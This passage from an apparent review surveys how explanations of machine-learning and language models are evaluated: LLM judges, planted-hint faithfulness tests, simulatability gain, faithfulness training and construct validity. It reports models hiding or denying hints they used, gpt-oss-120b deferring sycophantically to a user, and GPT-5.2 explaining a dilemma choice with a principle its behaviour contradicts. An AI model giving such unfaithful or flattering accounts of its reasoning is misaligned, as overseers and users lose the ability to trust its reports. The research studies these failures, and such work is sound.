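Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score transparency directly by asking it, "How clearly are the ML model's inner workings revealed?" A separate question covered faithfulness: "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?"

The researchers trained four predictive models: logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs), random forests and XGBoost (which both combine many decision trees), and a neural network. They explained the models' behaviour with five methods, including SHAP and DiCE, which searches for changes to the input that would reverse a prediction. GPT-5.4 scored each explanation in the roles of a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. This produced 17,252 records with eight ratings each.

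The main analysis uses the 9,988 records for explanations without plots. These explanations are mostly lists of inputs and numbers with a short legend, so the results may not apply to running prose. Also, 95% of the records concern artificial datasets, whose inputs have no real-world meaning and whose predictions no manager or end user would have to act on.

GPT-5.4 gave the explanations an average of 5.70 for clarity but only 3.03 for transparency. This gap counts in its favour, because a judge with only one overall impression would have given both similar scores. The persona GPT-5.4 adopted affected its simplicity scores most. As an end user, it rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than as a developer, but transparency only about 0.3 points lower. Lower simplicity scores for end users are plausible, but nobody has checked them against real end users and developers, since the human study averaged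 over all the personas. The differences may only reflect stereotypes in GPT-5.4's training data.

In that study, 48 people rated explanations for one telecoms customer. The comparison with GPT-5.4 covers four of these explanations, which SHAP and DiCE produced for XGBoost and the neural network. Four explanations and eight criteria give 32 pairs of average human and GPT-5.4 scores, and their rank correlation was 0.693. This correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because it pools the criteria. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to score clarity higher than transparency, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest.

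For transparency alone, the correlation was 1.000, so people and GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations identically. But four items have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in 24. If people and GPT-5.4 agreed only that the two SHAP explanations were more transparent than the two from DiCE, their rankings would still match one time in four by chance. For actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps with the next decision, the correlation was −0.894, so the rankings were nearly opposite. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these separate figures exploratory. Neither the participants nor GPT-5.4 could look inside the models, so at best they agreed about how transparent the explanations seemed.

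### What the judge knew about the model

The transparency scores depended heavily on the type of model. Explanations of logistic regression scored 1.57 points higher than those of the neural network, and about one point higher than those of random forests and XGBoost. Part of this gap may be deserved, because a list of contributions describes almost everything a logistic regression does but leaves out most of what happens in a neural network.

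However, the prompt told GPT-5.4 which type of model it was, and textbooks commonly describe logistic regression as transparent and neural networks as black boxes. The scores may partly reflect the label. This is an inference, because Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did not vary the label, but in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a label alone changed the scores of identical content. A direct test would show the judge the same explanation twice, with a different model type named in the prompt each time. The human ratings can't be used to test this because they didn't include logistic regression.

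Comparing GPT-5.4 with other judges also doesn't show whether it responded to the labels or to the explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 scored the same 9,988 prompts, and their transparency scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.67 and 0.60. All three judges read the same labels, so we would expect this agreement in either case. They agreed less about how understandable the explanations were overall, which ought to be easier to judge from the text. Those scores correlated at 0.18 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral, and at about zero between Claude and Mistral.

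The faithfulness scores raise a similar doubt. GPT-5.4's scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.127) to the results of a test that removes inputs from the data, starting with those the explanation calls most important, and measures how much the prediction changes. But the scores correlated strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with three measures of stability, how similar an explanation stays when the input changes slightly.

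GPT-5.4 saw one explanation at a time, so it could not have observed stability. The correlation most likely arose because the comparison mixed two methods, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. SHAP's explanations tended to be more stable, and GPT-5.4 rated them 2.23 points higher for faithfulness. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may account for part of the correlation. The prompts also named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have based its scores on SHAP's reputation.

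Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the judge for large-scale screening and following up with human studies. That seems reasonable for clarity. But screening for transparency and faithfulness could mislead developers, who might discard a good explanation of a neural network because the prompt contains the words "neural network".

### Explanations of software failures

Other studies tested judges on prose. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, the judges marked each explanation as pass or fail, and they agreed with people more often on causes and actions than on brevity. The paper concludes that judges can reliably replace people on causes and actions, but the published pass rates, which were used to calculate the last column below, make that doubtful.

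| Criterion | Three judges' agreement with people | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 82–90% | 91% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 71–77% | 78% |
| Says what to do next | 85–90% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 57–59% | 58% |

On every criterion, a judge that passed all the explanations without reading them would have agreed with the human raters about as often as the best of the three language models did. Grok-4.1-fast passed every explanation on the "what to do next" criterion, where it had the highest agreement of the three. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same figures, is between −0.02 and 0.16.

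The imperfect match between the judges and people is largely due to the sample. On the three criteria about causes and actions, at least half of the participants passed each explanation, so there were hardly any bad ones to catch. Brevity was the only criterion with many failures, and the judges missed most of them, passing about 90% of the labels while people passed 58%. People also found brevity the hardest criterion to apply, so a perfect match was not possible.

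Better evidence for the judges comes from a test in which a model used the explanations to repair the software. In the most favourable case, repairs succeeded 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations and 34% with the lowest. The total score also included two simple automatic checks, for readability and references to the code, but the study found that the judged criteria about causes and actions were more informative. Some of the gap probably arose because the researchers varied how much information the model received about each failure, and having the code and the failed test could improve both the explanation and the repair.

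### Explanations from compressed models

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied whether quantization, which stores a language model's numbers less precisely to save memory, makes the model's self-explanations worse. 48 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and three judge models rated the same examples. No correlation between the judges' ratings and the people's was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that judge models can't replace people for this purpose.

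The result is weaker evidence against model judges than it sounds. The reported p-values suggest the correlations were calculated from only 12 averages, one for each version of the explaining models. With 12 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The highest correlations for natural-language explanations were about 0.5, so the judges may agree moderately with people on these. For the other kind of self-explanation in the study, where the model rewrites the input to change its own answer, the correlations were weak or negative.

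The judges also gave much higher scores than people did. DeepSeek-R1's average trustworthiness scores for natural-language explanations ranged from 4.21 to 5.00, while people's ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. Small differences are easy to miss when so many scores are near the top of the scale. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both gave their lowest scores to the version that people trusted least. Judges like these might therefore detect a badly damaged model but miss the subtler losses that interested Wang and colleagues.

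DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of trustworthiness correlated with each other at 0.86, far more strongly than either model's ratings correlated with people's. Agreement between language models is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with them.

### Explanations with an answer key

Judges did best in the study by Khan and colleagues, where AI agents explained circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. The researchers used 84 small networks whose workings they knew in advance, so the judges and two human raters could compare each explanation with a correct description. One agent wrote that a component computes the running share of the letter "x" by attending mostly to earlier x's. The component in fact attends equally to all earlier letters, so the explanation earned only partial credit.

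| Criterion | Agreement between the two people (kappa) | Agreement between judges and people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the component correctly | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Describes the whole task correctly | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Proposes a sound test of its hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.48 |

These values correct for chance, and the sample contained many wrong explanations, so the agreement on the first two criteria is much stronger evidence than the percentages for software failures. It also fits the doubts about XAI-Arena, because a judge with a correct description only has to compare two texts, while GPT-5.4 had to rate faithfulness without knowing how the model worked. Most developers have no such description, because they would not need an explanation if they did. They can still test a judge on small systems they fully understand, although a judge that passes there may do worse without a correct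 description.

Khan and colleagues dropped the third criterion, the soundness of the proposed test, from their official measures because agreement was too weak. The two people agreed with each other no better than the model judges agreed with them. *MA-Bench* requires a model grader to agree with the experts at least as well as they agree with one another. Applied to these figures, that condition would reverse the choice, narrowly rejecting the judges on the two criteria that people could score reliably and accepting them on the one that people could not.

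## Does a high score mean the explanation is true to the system?

Suppose two models read the record of the 62-year-old man, diagnose heart disease, and write the same explanation, which gives chest pain and high cholesterol as the reasons. The first model would change its answer if he were 41, but the second would not, so the first model's explanation leaves out something that decided its answer. No rubric, rater or judge model that sees only the text can tell the two apart. In XAI-Arena, for instance, GPT-5.4's faithfulness scores were almost unrelated to the results of a test that removed inputs. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to change the system's input and compare its behaviour with its explanation.

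### Planting a hint

One way to test whether an explanation is true to the system is to plant an influence on the system's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues gave the founding demonstration for modern language models in 2023. They added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion. Later researchers found that some reasoning models denied seeing a hint in a question even though they had used it.

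Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out a typical version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different option at random, add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, have a judge model check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

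The score is the share of switches in which it does:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{switches whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

The test covered three small models and three kinds of hint. In every combination of model, hint and question set, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the switches.

Zaman and Srivastava doubt that an omission makes reasoning unfaithful, because every explanation is incomplete. To show that reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answers, they replaced all of that reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

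*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model decided). Reasoning can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful if it leads the model to the answer suggested by a hint but never mentions the hint.

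Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 0.9. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, that chance would only need to be about 13% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares marking an option, extra attempts hardly increased the chance of a mention. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the remaining reasons false, but a patient reads only one explanation, and if it omits the hint, the patient doesn't learn what changed the answer.

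Hint tests also only work on models whose answers change when they are given hints. Mayne and colleagues expect these tests to stop working as models improve, because hints will change too few answers to score. This had not happened with every model by early 2026. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found that their planted cues changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to exam questions.

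### Counting needless mentions

A model could get full marks on a hint test by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues describe this loophole in a similar test that inserts single words. They close it by also counting mentions of words that made no difference.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and was asked whether the older man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle this. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", it gave 94% to "yes". Its explanation for the new answer cited the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

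Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each edit: whether it changed the answer, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. It can be calculated from four counts:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The score is 1 when the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 when the mentions carry no information about which words mattered, as when a model mentions words at random. The invented counts below show how the score also depends on which edits are chosen.

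| | Half of 1,000 edits change the answer | 5% of 1,000 edits change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer, mentioned (*a*) | 400 | 40 |
| Changed the answer, not mentioned (*b*) | 100 | 10 |
| No change, mentioned (*c*) | 50 | 95 |
| No change, not mentioned (*d*) | 450 | 855 |
| Phi-CCT | 0.70 | 0.45 |

In both columns, the explanations mention 80% of the words that mattered and 10% of those that didn't. The score is lower in the second column only because a smaller share of the words there mattered. Two Phi-CCT scores are therefore comparable only if a similar share of the edits changed the answer. In practice, random insertions rarely change an answer.

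Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure, F-AUROC, to remove this dependence. They ask the model for explanations ranging from concise to comprehensive, and calculate how well the words it mentions separate influential words from the rest. A score of 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. They tested 75 models, and the larger and more capable ones tended to score higher on every measure.

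An explanation can mention a word without admitting that it influenced the answer. "This 62-year-old reports chest pain, a sign of heart disease" mentions the patient's age but gives it no role in the diagnosis, yet a program that searches for the inserted word would count the sentence as an admission. Word insertion also tests only what the researcher adds, so it doesn't test the influence of the man's age, which was in the record from the start.

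### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability gain measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, so it doesn't require searching the explanation for particular words. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, then predicts the model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation reports how the model uses a patient's age, it should help the observer predict the answer for a patient of a different age.

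Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

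The researchers used six collections of records, including heart patients, employees and bank customers, and one collection of moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. They turned each case into prose with a question that had two possible answers. For the second question, they chose another case from the same collection instead of editing the text. In the records, the two cases differed in at most two features. This produced 7,000 pairs. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers, and five models served as predictors. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the predictors.

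| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest. Very small models did badly, but among proprietary models gain was not clearly linked to size. The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma models made predictions worse.

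The score also depends on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the best predictor, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, a normalized gain of about 23%. For Qwen3-32B, the weakest, the same calculation gives 34%. Scores differ between predictors even after normalizing, so a score means little unless the developer also names the predictors.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families. The drop was statistically significant for every family, which is evidence for some self-knowledge.

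Explanations from another model achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though that model had no information about how the first one had decided and gave its own reasons for the same answer. Those reasons may often be accurate, because models trained on similar data probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. Still, a gain of 35% is weak evidence that a model's explanations describe how it decided, unless another model's explanations do clearly worse. It would make sense to publish the gains from both sets of explanations.

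Some of the gain may also come from explanations making the answer seem less likely to change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12 to 20% with them. Seeing several reasons for a diagnosis may simply lead them to assume that altering one detail won't change it.

One of the 5 to 15% of explanations that misled every predictor came from GPT-5.2. In a dilemma where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, it went straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Some cases in this group are less clear, because an explanation counts as highly misleading whenever all five predictors answer wrongly after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without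 it.

### Randomness, wording and unnatural edits

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input are unreliable for language models. They do not discuss simulatability, but their objections apply to it because it also compares a model's answers to two inputs.

A reversal after an edit may be random, and choosing natural cases does not prevent this. Mayne and colleagues' main results use one answer per question, but they also had two models answer the questions repeatedly and calculated the best score for a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while both models' actual gains were about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as incomplete explanations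 or predictors that use them badly.

The objection about sensitivity to wording is harder to answer. If removing a comma can change an answer, a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. Mayne and colleagues wrote all the records in a collection from one template, which minimizes stray differences. They also changed the role in the prompt, for example from a diagnosis assistant to a physician or a cardiologist, and Qwen3-32B's gain stayed between 26 and 30%. But the average can stay stable even if many individual answers change with the wording. A more direct check would be to reword the same patient's record several times and count how often the diagnosis changes.

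Inserting a random adverb can produce a sentence that no one would write, and the model may refuse to answer or react to the oddness. Natural cases avoid this problem because records from a real dataset describe combinations of features that actually occur. However, researchers need many similar cases, which exist for patients and bank customers but rarely for open-ended conversations. And when two cases differ in more than one feature, the test does not show which difference changed the answer.

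### Prediction without the mechanism

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* presents simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a judge model does the predicting. But an explanation can support correct predictions and still misdescribe the process. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the carrying method taught in schools. It did not carry digits, but anyone who believed the explanation would still correctly predict its answers to other sums, as long as the model adds correctly.

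Many readers have little need to know the model's internal steps. An auditor looking for age discrimination, for example, only needs to know whether age changes the diagnosis. The internal steps matter more when the model gets inputs unlike any that researchers have tried, because a rule that fits the tested cases may then fail. Being able to predict a diagnosis also doesn't show whether it is right, which is the question error verifiability addresses.

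A true explanation can also produce no gain if the observer could already predict the answer or can't apply the explanation to the new question. This makes null results hard to interpret, including an important one from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

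Karvonen and colleagues then asked the models to explain their odd behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Before any special training, the explanations did not help. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient's record has a short list of features that could be the cause, while almost anything in a conversation could be.

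In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. With the show at the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A gain measured on patient records may not hold for a chatbot's explanations of its mistakes.

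Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, one of which describes it in prose. None of them improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The prose tool's output often mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

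### Training models to be faithful

A test that scores explanations can also supply a reward for training. Hase and Potts rewarded a model when its written reasoning allowed a second model to predict how the first would answer without a planted cue. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers trained the model on the successful rewrites.

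In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, saying the act was minor. After training, it still deferred to the user, but a reader could tell, because it first argued that the act was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

The training raised the score for detecting a cue's influence by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the monitoring model detected 87% of influential cues, up from 12% before the training. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the improvement did not come from the model attributing its answers to cues indiscriminately. The score also improved on cues and question sets that the model had not trained on.

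It did not generalise much further. For cues that argue *against* an option, the score of another model, Qwen3-235B, rose only from 53 to 57%, while for cues in favour of one it rose from 34 to 72%. Hase and Potts also trained models separately on more general variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. This raised prediction accuracy by about 2 points, but on two of the four question sets the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. They found no transfer between the planted cues and the general variations.

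In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used the idea behind Phi-CCT to design a reward. They rewarded models when their explanations mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 for two small models, and reached 0.69 on question sets the models had not trained on. Half of the insertions in these experiments changed the answer, and the scores would be lower for ordinary text, where influential insertions are rare.

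The researchers also taught the models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer, but the models still did not mention the influence in their explanations. The paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607 both for prediction after this training and for disclosure after the reward training when the insertion was a biased hint, so one pair may be a copying error.

Training again transferred poorly to another kind of insertion. A Llama model trained on random words scored 0.178 on biased hints. Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words. Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions mattered by testing each model before training. If a model's decisions changed during training, some of those labels were out of date, and part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels.

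Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied outdated labels directly. They trained models to answer how their response would change without a given cue, using the original model's behaviour as the answer key. They also added a penalty that kept behaviour close to the original, though some behaviour still changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 63 to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much their models' behaviour changed, so it is unclear how much this finding supports their results.

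Guo and colleagues also provide some of the evidence about mechanism that prediction tests don't. They copied the model's internal activity on one question into its processing of another, at many points in the network. The copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model used much of the same processing for both. But each model was trained on a single type of cue, and its "explanation" was a prediction of its own answer, not an account of its reasons.

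Karvonen and colleagues tested both skills on a much wider range of behaviour. They first trained two models to predict whether an edit to a conversation would change what the models themselves did. This skill carried over to planted hints and to conversations from a new source. After training, the models predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which made the same predictions from the transcript alone.

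Training the same models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, became better at recognising when a planted hint had decided its answer, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model mostly learned to cite the hint whether or not it had mattered. When users had stated an opinion, it attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had influenced the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. A hint test that scored only the influential cases would therefore have given the smaller model a high score.

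On real conversations, the trained explanations of both models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A developer who trains on one test therefore needs a different test to find out whether the explanations have become more faithful.

It is also unclear how much models can report about themselves that an outsider could not learn. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own, with the same amount of data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The researchers suggest that an advantage from self-knowledge might appear only with more training data. Mayne and colleagues found such an advantage in models without special training, but it was only a few percentage points.

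## How can one tell whether a transparency measure is valid?

A score for an explanation's faithfulness can't be checked against a known true value. Psychologists had the same problem with qualities such as anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to address it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Researchers work out what else should be true if a test measures the quality, and then check. For example, if a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them. The scores should also be mostly unrelated to career plans, because otherwise the questionnaire may be measuring ambition.

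No single result can establish whether a transparency measure is valid. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems and also treats validity as a matter of degree.

A measure can turn out to be better than the standard it started from. People first accepted thermometers because their readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted physical laws better, so we now trust them more. A transparency score could likewise start as an imitation of human ratings and become more trustworthy than they are, but we would need other evidence to show that.

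### Six kinds of evidence

Measurement theorists divide up the evidence in different ways. The table adapts their categories to a score for the heart-disease model's explanations.

| Evidence | A test an evaluator could run |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept | Define the quality, then check that some scoring item would react if it were missing |
| Reliability | Score the same explanations again next month, with other raters or a newer judge model |
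| Agreement with other measures of the same quality | Compare faithfulness scores with what happens when researchers change the ages and symptoms in the records |
| Separation from different qualities | Check that faithfulness scores do not simply follow fluency scores |
| Response to planted defects | Delete the true cause, keep the style, and see whether the score falls |
| Prediction of an outcome that matters | Check whether clinicians reject more wrong diagnoses when the explanations score higher |

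Coverage is worth checking early because people use the same name for different things. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three papers that tested judge models against these ratings, one used that definition, one used its own and one gave none. The questionnaire items that Silva and colleagues labelled "transparency" would also fail a coverage check because they were about usefulness.

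Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested the reliability of 12 judge models by having them score student essays at least three times each. Averaging repeated scores made a judge more consistent with itself but no more accurate. Newer versions of a model also scored differently from older ones in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian exam. A hospital that tracks its explanation scores could therefore easily mistake an update to the judge for a change in its own system. Sunkavalli proposes a small check, scoring the same 20 essays again after each update, which caught four of the five shifts.

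For the last row of the table, the outcome must be something the score doesn't already include. Jacobs and Wallach describe American software that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a stand-in for their needs. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because they had not had the same access to care. Comparing the predictions with patients' health revealed this problem, which a comparison with later costs would have missed. For explanations, suitable outcomes include simulatability gain and the number of wrong diagnoses that clinicians catch.

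*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) adds a control to such tests. A judge model has to recover information from an explanation, and then from the explanation of a closely related text for which the right answer is different. If the judge does equally well with both explanations, the topic alone was enough for it to succeed.

### Two qualities, two methods

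Agreement and separation are easiest to assess together. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, if clinicians and a judge model both score 200 explanations for faithfulness and for fluency, there are four sets of scores and six correlations between them. The invented numbers below show two patterns these correlations might form.

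| Scores compared | Pattern that supports validity | Pattern of a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: clinicians and judge | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Fluency: clinicians and judge | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Clinicians: faithfulness and fluency | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Judge: faithfulness and fluency | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Clinicians' faithfulness and judge's fluency | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Clinicians' fluency and judge's faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.43 |

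In the middle column, clinicians' ratings of each quality track the judge's much more closely than either scorer's faithfulness ratings track their own fluency ratings. The scores seem to depend on which quality is being rated and little on who rates it.

The clinicians' faithfulness scores match the judge's *fluency* scores as well as they match its faithfulness scores. Readers would miss this if a developer published only the 0.45 for faithfulness in the right-hand column, which looks respectable on its own. The most likely reason is that each scorer reports one overall impression twice, which psychologists call a halo effect. Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much this distorts the judge's scores. If faithfulness and fluency are really independent, the correlation of 0.80 between the judge's two scores means that at least 64% (0.80²) of the variation in its faithfulness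 scores has nothing to do with faithfulness. This estimate would be too high if fluent explanations also tended to be more faithful.

Campbell and Fiske found a common problem in the psychology of their day. Measures of different traits taken with the same method often correlated more strongly than measures of the same trait taken with different methods. In one study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

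A developer can reduce halo by changing how the judge works. Having the judge score each quality in a separate call roughly halved halo in Sunkavalli's test. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the judge of writing quality never sees the source text, so it can't lower the writing score because the text doesn't support a claim.

Even the good pattern would be weak evidence that the scores measure faithfulness. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Clinicians and a judge model are quite similar methods, since both only read the text. They may agree because both are rating plausibility, which also differs from fluency.

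Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is a tool that is meant to predict reoffending but counts only arrests, which would agree with other tools that make the same mistake. A faithfulness score should therefore be compared with a test of behaviour, such as changing a patient's age and seeing whether the AI's answer changes. XAI-Arena's faithfulness scores failed such a comparison.

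### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can also mean that the ratings are noisy. If clinicians would score the same explanations somewhat differently next week, their scores can't agree perfectly with anything. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}} = \frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.60$$

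Here the observed correlation is 0.45, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the clinicians and 0.8 for the judge. With ratings this noisy, even perfect underlying agreement would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.75, so the underlying correlation is higher than 0.45.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are random and unrelated. A shared preference for long or fluent explanations violates this assumption, and the correction inflates its effect too. If the fluency scores are as reliable as the faithfulness scores, the correction raises the 0.45 correlation for faithfulness in the right-hand column to 0.60, but it also raises the 0.44 correlation between the clinicians' faithfulness scores and the judge's fluency scores to 0.59. The two correlations remain nearly equal, which still points to a general impression.

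### Two reliable panels

Ratings can also be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07.

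Noise in the ratings doesn't explain why the judge agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Correcting for unreliability raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, and none of the six judges, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, came close to matching the crowdworkers' ratings.

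The crowdworkers did agree with one another, but apparently not about which systems wrote better summaries. The news article being summarized explained 11 to 16% of the variation in their ratings. The system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce, so a developer could not use these ratings to find the best system. In the experts' ratings, the system explained 18 to 34% of the variation.

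The experts were not necessarily right. They rated the summaries in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, rose from 0.41 to 0.71, so part of their reliability may come from mutual influence. Narayanan also tested only one family of judges on one set of summaries, and clinicians and patients may not differ this much about explanations. Still, anyone who reports that a judge agrees with people should specify which group of people it agrees with.

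### Agreement on average, disagreement about cases

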